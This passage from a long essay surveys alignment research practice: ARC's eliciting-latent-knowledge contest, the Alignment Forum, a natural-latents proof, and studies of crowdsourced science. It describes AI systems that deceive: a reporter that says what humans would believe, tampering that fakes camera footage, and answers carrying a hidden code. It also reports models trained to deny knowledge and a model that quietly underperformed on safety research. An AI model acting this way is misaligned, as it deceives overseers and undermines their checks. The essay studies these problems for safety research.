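In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposed a compromise. It keeps the forum's recommendations but treats them as cooperation with one's past self, which is separate from decision theory proper. A player could then agree with Schwarz that refusing Omega is the rational choice, and pay the $100 anyway. If that is right, part of the dispute has been about what to call "rational". Settling the dispute would still not give researchers a definition of logical counterfactuals, which they need before they can program any of this.

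## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge, 2022

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a long report on how to train an AI system to say what it knows instead of what a person would believe. A month later ARC offered prizes for ideas on this conceptual problem. Unlike the LessWrong discussion of decision theory, the contest had a deadline and a judge.

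### The diamond in the vault

The report describes a hypothetical vault full of sensors and mechanical defences, which an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. They would give a high rating to a sequence that ends with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera.

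The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict that video correctly, and in this sense it knows about the tampering. ARC did not need a general definition of knowledge, because it asked only about plain facts that a model relies on for its own predictions. A photograph of a chessboard makes no predictions, so it is not a counterexample here.

ARC planned to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases.

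- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator finds the diamond and checks whether it is on the pedestal.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
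|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so training does not favor the direct translator. If the people labeling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it repeats those mistakes. ARC wanted a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator.

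### Builders and breakers

ARC's researchers treat such problems as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a human simulator or some other dishonest reporter. One counterexample defeats the proposal, and the builder tries again.

Most of the report's test cases assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of quantities with arrows showing which depend on which. This let ARC define a direct translator fairly precisely, as one that calculates the value of each quantity in the human network from the values in the predictor's. Real AI systems are much messier, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a general method should also work on a predictor this simple.

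ARC used this worst-case rule because it wanted methods that would still work on future systems nobody can yet examine. Holden Karnofsky, a member of its board, gave another reason in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). He worried that theorists could easily spend years on "fake progress", because they have no clear way to tell whether an insight matters. Under the worst-case rule they can propose an idea and reject it on the same day. The disadvantage is that the rule also excludes methods that fail only in far-fetched situations, even though such methods could be very useful in practice.

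The contest rules were more lenient. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants could win without solving the problem if they proposed a method that survived every counterexample ARC had published, so that refuting it would require a new one. ARC listed nine features that a difficult case might have. For example, the human simulator might be far simpler and faster to run than the direct translator, and tampering might leave no trace that any later test could detect. Any proposal that met this standard would earn $5,000, and a sufficiently promising one that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000.

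Anyone could enter, and ARC encouraged people to ask "dumb questions" in public comments. But entrants sent their proposals to ARC in private documents, and ARC published summaries only after the deadline. The contest therefore resembled a broadcast search more than a polymath project, though some ideas did pass between entrants. David Dalrymple, who had won $5,000 for an idea he posted before the contest, said in a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that he would have been half as likely to think of it without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize. By this reckoning, Viteri's comment accounted for half the chance of success, and the two shared the credit for that half equally because neither could have produced it alone.

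ARC had received 197 proposals by the deadline of 15 February 2022. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won $50,000.

### Rewarding a reporter that helps another AI

ARC's list of the best proposals has 29 entries under six strategies. Sixteen of them proposed some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI system.

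The idea starts from a difference between the two reporters. A human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or a thief has faked the video, so its answers contain less information about the vault than the other reporter's. Rewarding more varied answers does not work, because a reporter could imagine many situations that fit the video and pick one at random. Entrants therefore tried to reward informative answers instead. In the most common version, a second AI system guesses the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and training rewards the reporter when the guesses are good.

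In the simplest counterexample, the reporter uses its choice of wording as a code. If it can word "yes" in eight different ways, each choice carries three bits of information, and a hundred such answers carry 300 bits. The second system could learn to read the code, so the reporter would earn its reward even if its answers were false. ARC gave only honourable mentions to proposals that such a code could defeat.

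Better proposals allowed only short fixed answers and required them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still hide information in its answers about anything the video doesn't settle, for instance by inventing events on the far side of the moon. Designers can exclude such irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the video also doesn't settle what is in the vault. The reporter could then use even its answer about tampering to encode information. ARC did not know whether a reporter could do this efficiently in general. It regarded the possibility as a substantial new assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make one.

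### Requiring continuity

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, wrote the only entry on the list about continuity. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows the diamond in its place. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, too fast for the camera to record.

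The vault is almost the same in the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly.

The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state does not vary smoothly with the world. If it stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" turns "the diamond is in the vault" into its opposite. The direct translator's answers then have to change abruptly, and a human simulator may come closer to being continuous. A smoother representation may not help either, because small causes sometimes have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found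 a definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

### Limiting or compressing what the reporter sees

A human simulator needs information about what the camera shows, whereas a direct translator needs the predictor's conclusions about the vault itself. Several entrants tried to use this difference by restricting which of the predictor's internal values the reporter could read.

- If training charges the reporter for each value it reads but lets it choose them, it may sometimes need fewer values to work out what a person would believe than to work out the truth. It will then be dishonest in those cases.
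- If the designers fix the values in advance, an honest reporter may not find what it needs. A predictor might store facts in the order in which it notices them, so that no fact has a regular place.
- If the designers show the reporter a random selection, a human simulator that needs far fewer values may be able to work with nearly every selection that would be enough for a direct translator.

Two other entries proposed having a separate AI system first compress the predictor's state. The summary would have to be good enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the video, which a human simulator needs. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that itself works out what a person would believe and stores only that. This makes an excellent summary because it omits everything a person would not understand.

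This counterexample is weaker than the others. The obvious way to build such a compressor is to go through every possible state of the world, which no computer could do. ARC acknowledged that it was unclear whether the method was feasible, and that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". An engineer might have developed the proposal further for that reason, but in the worst-case game it still counted as broken. It did earn a prize.

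### How ARC judged

Karnofsky described ARC at the start of the contest as two people, Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC admitted making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes and had no time to correct them. Some decisions depended on whether a counterexample was new or a close variant of a published one, and ARC called that question ambiguous in at least one case.

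The counterexamples were informal too. A breaker described an AI system that would defeat the proposal but did not have to prove that anyone could build it, and the entrant could not appeal to an independent judge. A proposal's survival would have shown only that ARC's researchers could not think of an objection. Outsiders can accept a theorem checked in Lean without knowing who proved it, but they can accept ARC's verdicts only by following the arguments themselves or trusting ARC.

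Even so, the check was better than none, because the written counterexamples gave entrants something definite to answer, which participants in the long argument about Omega often lacked. For example, entrants who read that a reporter could hide a code in its wording could see at once why the simplest version of their idea failed, and many had already tried to prevent such a code.

### What the convergence shows

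ARC wrote that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had also considered, and it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be".

The crowd may have added little. The unclaimed $50,000 supports this interpretation, since ARC had set it aside for ideas that were new to it and especially promising. Gowers's argument from luck also depends on people trying different things. When more than half of the best entries share a strategy, a sixteenth person proposing it hardly raises the chance of a solution.

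The convergence can also be read as a finding. If strangers keep arriving at the same few ideas, those are probably the natural ways to attack the problem, and the way they fail shows where the difficulty lies. Most entrants looked for a measurable difference between honest and dishonest reporters, and most counterexamples described a more elaborate human simulator that removed this difference and was still simpler than the direct translator. A successful method would apparently need some reason why honesty is easier to learn than dishonesty.

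The entrants' agreement is weaker evidence than the agreement among Turing and the others who defined computation in the 1930s, because they started from different places and the entrants all started from one report. That report had already described several strategies and explained why they failed, and the contest rules advised people to look at the model's internal structure instead of collecting better data. Some entrants also discussed their ideas at retreats in Berkeley. So the agreement may reflect ARC's framing as much as the problem, and the first reading fits the evidence on new ideas better.

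Newcomers reached the organisers' own ideas within weeks, which shows that ARC had explained the problem well. Karnofsky, who had never programmed a neural network, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest. His proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

### What entrants and the field gained

Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires" for ARC, and ARC itself wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The contest did better at these goals than at finding a solution. Jacob Hilton, who won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another, is now ARC's vice president of research. Marks now works at the AI company Anthropic and still studies hidden knowledge in language models. One unsuccessful entrant reported spending a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, but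 also learning some basics of machine learning. Talented people like Hilton and Marks might have entered the field anyway, so nobody can say how much of this was due to ARC's $274,000.

The problem also spread outside ARC. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes that research group's own project on it, and researchers still use ARC's terms for the two reporters. This meets part of the standard for a better question, since people who had not written the report found it worth working on. But ARC had formulated the question before the contest began, so the entrants deserve credit only for spreading and testing it.

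The report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The contest had stopped making progress towards a solution by the time it closed that February, and the worst-case problem is still unsolved in late 2026.

### From reporters to heuristic arguments

ARC's researchers then moved to the more basic question of how to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. They hoped to make heuristic arguments precise. Heuristic arguments are reasoned estimates that, unlike proofs, can turn out to be wrong. In the vault example, the model normally predicts that the camera will show the diamond because the diamond is there. A formal explanation of that prediction might let researchers detect when the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, such as a faked video. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly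 detection.

The hope has not worked out so far. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". In the account's example of the work that replaced it, the task is to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. One method is to test a random sample. If 520 out of 1,000 numbers have the property, the estimate is 52 percent. A mechanistic estimate starts from a general reason to expect about half, and treats each test as information about the tested number alone. The same 520 successes then raise the estimate only from 50 to about 50.000002 percent.

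Here the cautious estimate is much better, because the true share is very close to half. ARC cares about the principle behind this estimate, which is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If an AI system would do something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. An estimate based on the system's internal structure might reveal the danger without an observed example.

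In *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), ARC announced the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reported success for one simple type of network, when the network is wide and its weights are still random, as they are before training. He compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

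The new question is far more exact than the old one, since anyone can compare two estimates and see which has the smaller error. But it came from several years of work by ARC's staff, not from the contest, and an answer for untrained networks would not make any AI system honest. Christiano, who returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that the plan requires everything a network does to have a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and finding such explanations to be practical, which he gives less than even odds.

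### A second contest, with a score

Once ARC had an exact question, it could run a contest in which a program measures each entry's error and no expert has to weigh informal arguments. In May 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed computing budget. ARC noted that its earlier prizes had been "either more pedagogical or less central" to its research. It also encouraged contestants to use language models, which are increasingly good at improving a well-defined score.

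Ranking entries by score rewarded methods that taught ARC less than it had hoped. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in the first phase were mostly variations on sampling, the approach ARC wanted to replace. For the second phase, ARC made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which suits its own methods better. It also reserved $30,000 across the two phases for the ideas that most improve its understanding. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* leaves that choice to ARC's discretion, so ARC still needed human judges for the part of the contest it cared about most.

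Contestants in Phase 1 shared little of their work. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, cites an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had scored better than his own, nearly all undocumented. The survey concludes that "score prizes reward silence". The 2022 contest also collected entries privately, but ARC then publicly explained the main ideas and their flaws.

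### Hidden knowledge in today's models

Other researchers have tested methods on real language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's answer was incorrect or evasive. These results are useful but would not satisfy ARC's rule. The remaining cases matter especially in the vault, because a system that searches for highly rated actions will tend to find those where the method misses the tampering.

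Marks is a coauthor of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model answered as if the user were a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it. The researchers could tell when a technique worked because they had planted the secret themselves. ARC's problem concerns facts that no person knows, so success in these tests is encouraging but does not test the hardest part of the problem.

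Some recent proposals also resemble ones that ARC received in 2022. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. Several entrants had suggested training on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, and ARC considered a version that labels each judgement with the overseer's quality. ARC objected that the model might learn only how the actual overseers behave, and respond badly when asked to imitate one better than any of them. Nobody has refuted that objection, though the method may still help with ordinary models.

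The practical need is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved away from their long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. They now prioritize methods that can help within 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words.

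## The Alignment Forum since 2018

Unlike ARC's contest, most conceptual work on alignment has no deadline or judge. Since 2018, much of it has appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish arguments and unfinished theories and criticise each other's work in the comments.

### Who may post

The forum replaced a smaller site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI opened to the public in March 2015 after several months of private use (MIRI, 2015). Many early users came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory. In *Welcome, new contributors!*, LaVictoire (2015) explained that MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join directly. LessWrong was awkward for this purpose because academics who followed links to its decision theory posts had wondered why the same site discussed polyamory,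 cryonics and Harry Potter.

Moderators could close discussions of machine learning in general, human rationality or "non-technical philosophizing". An early version of the rules also excluded anything that nobody could yet model mathematically. A reader objected that this would rule out attempts to find a mathematical formulation, and might encourage people to disguise vague ideas with mathematical symbols. The reader had a good point, and the wording then changed.

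The team behind LessWrong launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018, after an open test period. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) named easier entry for newcomers as one of its core goals. The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference instead, but they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

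Only 50 to 100 members could post and comment on the forum directly. Everything they wrote also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum.

*Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) describes a second way to get work onto the forum, which the site added that August. Non-members could submit work and get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if the work was rejected. Full membership usually required several existing members to be excited about a person's work, and working professionally on alignment was not enough.

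### What the forum produced

By the Alignment Forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. During the test period, 34 invited users had estimated how much they would write, and their estimates totaled one post and three comments a day.

For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 forum posts and 707 research preprints. They found that annual output had grown from fewer than 20 articles in 2017 to more than 400. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints. Most forum posts had a single author and almost none had five or more, partly because many users could not list co-authors until 2019.

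A program sorted the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. One group, which Kirchner and colleagues labelled alignment foundations, contained 988 articles. Its five most prolific authors wrote 444 of these, or 45 percent, assuming they co-wrote none with each other. In the group on aligning tools such as language models, the top five wrote at most 13 percent. So a few people produced much of the conceptual work, as in the polymath projects. These figures don't show whether other researchers found the articles useful.

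### Reviewing posts in depth

Comments posted within an hour are a weak check on a long argument. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Adam Shimi (2021) asked readers which posts deserved a careful review. Shimi, Collman and Perret then reviewed posts in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum* to get a better idea of what peer review in alignment would look like. They began with a post about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power.

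Other researchers have since discussed whether to make such reviews routine. Supporters expect reviews to catch errors, make writing clearer and help research groups use each other's results. They point out that academic venues have few reviewers who know the field and are slow, with four months considered a good turnaround. One sceptic predicted that forum reviewers would not engage with the details, because commenters rarely did so and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. Another participant opposed a separate alignment journal because it would divide readers' attention.

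The time reviews take is another obstacle. One person who later reviewed a post about reading a model's internal activity reported spending about eight hours on the review, half of it rereading the paper and earlier work. Reviewing two posts a day at that pace would take nearly three people working full time.

### A $500 question about concepts

A precisely stated problem is a better test of the founders' claim about peer review, because outsiders can tell whether the comments improved the answer. John Wentworth, one of the forum's most prolific authors, and his collaborator David Lorell posed one in April 2025 and offered $500 for a proof.

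The problem comes from Wentworth and Lorell's work on when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. Two minds can make the same predictions while using quite different concepts. In practice, people's concepts match well enough for babies to learn new words from a handful of examples. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) looks for conditions that would guarantee a translation, including between people and AI systems. ARC needed a similar translation from its predictor's model of the vault into human concepts.

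A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observations. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** To someone who knows Λ, *X*₁ reveals nothing more about *X*₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation on its own is enough to work out Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one. In a simpler example, two machines each print two digits. The natural latent is the first digit, which is random but always the same on both printouts. Each machine generates its second digit separately at random.

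Now suppose that Alice's model contains a natural latent, and that Bob's model makes the same predictions using some other latent that satisfies mediation. Then Bob's latent determines Alice's. In the exact case, Alice can calculate her latent from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone and get the same value. Given Bob's latent, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's latent leaves just one possible value for Alice's.

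Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob may use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because someone who already knows *X*₁ can learn nothing more from it about *X*₂. The guarantee then requires that he can calculate Alice's latent from *X*₁. He may use *X*₂ instead, so he must be able to calculate her latent from *X*₂ too.

### The conjecture

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell had two ways of measuring the error. Let H(Λ ∣ *X*₁) be the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing *X*₁, and let I(*X*₁; *X*₂ ∣ Λ) be how much *X*₁ reveals about *X*₂ to someone who already knows Λ. Both versions require I(*X*₁; *X*₂ ∣ Λ) ≤ ε for some small error ε. They differ in the form of redundancy they require:

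- A **deterministic** natural latent has H(Λ ∣ *X*₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ ∣ *X*₂) ≤ ε. Each observation almost settles the value of Λ, in the sense that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines.
- A **stochastic** natural latent has I(Λ; *X*₂ ∣ *X*₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; *X*₁ ∣ *X*₂) ≤ ε. After one observation, the other adds almost nothing about Λ, but Λ may still be uncertain.

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin several hundred times in each of two batches. The coin's exact bias is roughly a stochastic natural latent for the two batches, but not a deterministic one, because neither batch is enough to determine the bias to ten decimal places. A rounded bias is easier to determine from one batch, but the batches are less independent for someone who knows only the rounded value.

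The conjecture was that there is a constant *C* such that, for any *X*₁ and *X*₂, if some Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε, then some Γ is a deterministic natural latent with error at most *C*ε. Wentworth and Lorell said that a *C* of 2 or 3 would be fine, but that they might have to make a judgement call about a much larger one. A proof would let them work with the simpler deterministic version without losing generality.

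While this bounty was open, they offered another for a related problem. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* said the money might be divided among people who posted essential intermediate steps, to encourage contestants to share unfinished work. ARC's scored contest in 2026 discouraged most entrants from sharing theirs.

### A proof, a flaw and another proof

Readers suggested strategies and test cases for the first problem, but none of them solved it. On 22 August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell posted their own proof, with *C* = 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the $500 bounty.

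The proof relied on a lemma from another of their posts, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling replaces Λ with a random value drawn from its distribution given only one of the observations. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition perfectly, and according to the lemma, its error on the other is at most nine times the original error. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell shrank all the errors together until they were tiny, then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are nearly equal.

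The approximation needs the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking both probabilities does not change their ratio. If one distribution gives an outcome a 2 percent chance and the other gives it 1 percent, dividing both by a thousand makes the difference tiny, but one is still twice the other.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the flaw in October. They had planned to try for the bounty as part of a project at Dovetail, according to *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The proof appeared first, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant. They needed about 20 hours to find the flaw and several more days to confirm it. Their first counterexample raised the error more than tenfold, and a later one raised it without limit, so the lemma is false for any constant.

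Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests and dismissed them as rounding errors. They now checked the problem and posted updates in the comments. By the third update, they thought it more than 80 percent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. Lorell soon proved a version of the lemma using a different measure of distance between distributions, but the original conjecture remained open.

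The episode supports the founders' claim about peer review. About two months after publication, outsiders caught an error that the authors had missed despite having evidence of it. But few posts on the forum get as much attention as this proof did. Harwood and Gillen studied it for days, and a British government research agency funded Harwood's part of the work.

Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture. In the cases they tried, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They could not prove the conjecture, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might do so within a year or two.

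It took less than a year. On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof in Lean, after about a month of experiments in which language models did much of the proving. It shows that for any *X*₁ and *X*₂ with finitely many possible values, and any latent Λ, there is a latent Γ such that

I(*X*₁; *X*₂ ∣ Γ) + H(Γ ∣ *X*₁) + H(Γ ∣ *X*₂) ≤ *C* × [I(*X*₁; *X*₂ ∣ Λ) + I(Λ; *X*₂ ∣ *X*₁) + I(Λ; *X*₁ ∣ *X*₂)]

with *C* = 1,771. One reader worried that the AI models had proved something other than what Lorell intended. But another user had already written the conjecture in Lean independently, without AI, and showed that Lorell's proof settled that version too. The result therefore stands. Participants using AI models then lowered *C* to 698 and later to 96, and one of them reported that it cannot be below 1.948.

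By the standard used for the polymath projects, the problem was partly solved in August 2026. The constant exists, but the best proven value is still far above the 2 or 3 that Wentworth and Lorell wanted. When Lorell announced the proof, he had not studied it closely and did not give a prose version. Several participants hoped that a proof with a much smaller constant would show why the theorem is true.

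People also disagree about how much the theorem matters. One of the people who extended it did not think it particularly important for the wider research on concepts, and an earlier reviewer of Wentworth's work called his technical ideas on the subject oversold. Researchers will have to judge the definition of a natural latent by whether it helps them find and translate the concepts inside real AI systems.

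### How a first paradigm might arise

Forum members also disagree about whether explaining and criticising general approaches, which they often call frames, is a good use of their time. Wentworth thinks researchers in a field without a paradigm have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and plans, because ideas have to spread this way before a paradigm can form.

Thomas Kwa thinks this misreads Kuhn, for whom a paradigm wins by solving its rivals' problems, not by everyone gradually settling on an average of their frames. He advises researchers to find out which problems the leading figures of other schools care about, then solve one with their own methods, though he grants that they must develop those methods first.

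Kwa is closer to Kuhn's account, but his advice works only if the schools can recognise each other's successes. Someone who has never heard of a natural latent cannot tell whether the 2026 theorem is impressive. Gillen, Harwood and the strangers with AI models could not have contributed without Wentworth's explanations. But by Kwa's test the theorem has not yet started a paradigm, because it solves a problem that arose within Wentworth and Lorell's own approach.

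Shimi argues that the field should not wait for a single paradigm. He summarizes alignment as "make AIs well-behaved" and separates three kinds of work: defining what "AIs" and "well-behaved" mean, exploring the consequences of a definition, and solving the problem as defined. Researchers can do each kind under several competing definitions at once. He thinks committing to one definition now would be premature, and a complete theory of something like agency could take decades, which the field may not have.

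One commenter replied that Shimi's scheme was itself an attempt to make alignment paradigmatic, and Shimi largely agreed. The commenter also asked what anyone should do differently because of the scheme. Shimi's most practical suggestion was that authors should state which definitions they assume. This would help forum readers, who often have to guess from the author's name how a post fits into the field.

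One commenter made a harsher criticism of what the forum rewards. He argued that researchers without a paradigm can either show what is wrong with someone else's or propose a useful new one, and that posts in MIRI's tradition almost always do the first. He compared the discussion to crabs in a bucket, and thought that papers written for academic readers had less of this problem. He therefore published mainly as preprints and cross-posted his constructive work to the forum, hoping to balance the criticism there. A respondent agreed that researchers didn't build on each other's approaches enough.

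But attacks can be productive when they target a precise claim. Gillen and Harwood set out to improve a proof and instead refuted it, and everyone involved, including its authors, accepted the result. An attack on a whole frame rarely ends so clearly, because the participants have no agreed way to tell whether it succeeded. The kind of problems people discuss may therefore explain the commenter's complaint as much as their manners do.

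### The case for working privately

Some researchers prefer to develop ideas away from any forum. In November 2018, less than a month after the launch, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default. One reason was that an insight into how minds work might also help people build more capable AI before anyone could make it safe. Another was that researchers can think more freely if they don't have to decide whether each idea is safe to share. Members of a small group also share background knowledge that people in an open thread have to explain to each newcomer.

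Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers already exchange many ideas through semi-public manuscripts and instant messages. This speeds up their work but makes the field harder for newcomers to follow. Working in private also removes some protection against mistakes. Wentworth and Lorell worked on their conjecture for four months and had access to every calculation they needed, but they didn't take the counterexamples seriously until two outsiders made them do so.

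### AI as a contributor

Language models now contribute to these discussions as well as to the proofs. After Lorell's announcement, one participant hoped for a stronger theorem in which Γ had to satisfy mediation at least as well as Λ. Another user, who found the mathematics too advanced, posted a counterexample from Claude. In it, *X*₁ is a fair coin toss and *X*₂ is an unreliable copy of it. A stochastic latent that reveals *X*₁ one time in a thousand, and otherwise reveals nothing, improves mediation slightly and causes a tiny redundancy error. A deterministic latent that reveals nothing cannot match this improvement, and any other deterministic latent has a redundancy error at least a thousand times as large. The first participant agreed that the stronger theorem was false.

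Someone who could not follow the argument supplied a correct objection to it, which is a striking change for a forum that depends on expert judgement. This worked because the claim was exact and others could check the counterexample. Models could also waste people's time. One researcher spent about two weeks prompting a model for a proof of the original conjecture and another week asking it to write the proof in Lean. He gave up after the model had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, because he could not tell how much of the work was real.

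A model might also underperform without anyone noticing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Lean would reject a false proof from such a model, but forum readers would have much more trouble noticing if it proposed a weak definition and withheld a better one.

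## Studies of contests, team size and communication in science

Social scientists can study research by comparing many contests, papers or groups, even though nobody can rerun Polymath1 without Tao or the Alignment Forum with half its members. But they need an outcome they can count, usually prizes or citations, and few of the problems in their samples are conceptual.

### InnoCentive: 166 laboratory problems

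InnoCentive, a firm that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly, runs broadcast searches for companies, mostly on problems their own scientists have already tried to solve. Jeppesen and Lakhani analysed 166 of these problems in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. Outsiders solved 49 of them, or 29.5 percent. On average, about 240 people read the full description of a problem and ten submitted a solution. Solved problems attracted about 17 submissions each and unsolved ones seven, though easier problems may have attracted more people.

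InnoCentive did not tell solvers who else was trying a problem, and only about a tenth of those who answered a survey had worked in a team. The solve rate is therefore evidence for opening problems to strangers, as an open forum does, but it can't be used to judge whether discussion among them helps.

Survey respondents also rated how far the problem lay from their own field, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each step away raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that outsiders see a problem differently and try methods that insiders would not consider. They cite a chemical engineering problem that a physicist solved with principles from electromagnetism. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, so the winners do not seem to have been generalists. Nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on an existing solution.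 So outsiders may have helped mainly by bringing ideas already familiar in other fields, much as people do on MathOverflow.

The finding about distance is weaker than its fame suggests. Only 39 winners answered the survey, and they rated their distance from the problem after the contest, when they may have known they had won. When the researchers left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Women were also more likely to win, which the researchers attribute to women's position outside the scientific establishment, but only seven winners in the sample were women.

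These findings are even harder to apply to conceptual problems. Before InnoCentive posted a problem, its staff helped the company that submitted it write a two- or three-page description, including the criteria for success. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider such criteria indispensable. They cite the prize that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but the clockmaker John Harrison could compete with a clock because the law specified how accurate the method had to be, not how it should work. ARC had no comparable specification for its 2022 contest and had to judge the entries by argument.

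### Foldit: a crowd with an automatic score

Foldit, an online game that University of Washington researchers released in 2008, uses a computed score instead of a judge. Players bend a model of a protein to find the shape it takes in nature. The program estimates the energy of each shape and gives low-energy shapes high scores, because proteins tend to settle into them. A player with no training in biochemistry can see immediately whether a change has helped.

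In *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010) tested players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players did better than a leading automated method on five and about as well on three. In 2011 a team of players modelled a viral enzyme whose structure other methods had failed to solve for more than a decade. The model was good enough for scientists to work out the true structure from X-ray data. Team members had taken turns improving one another's versions, so this was closer to collaboration than anything on InnoCentive.

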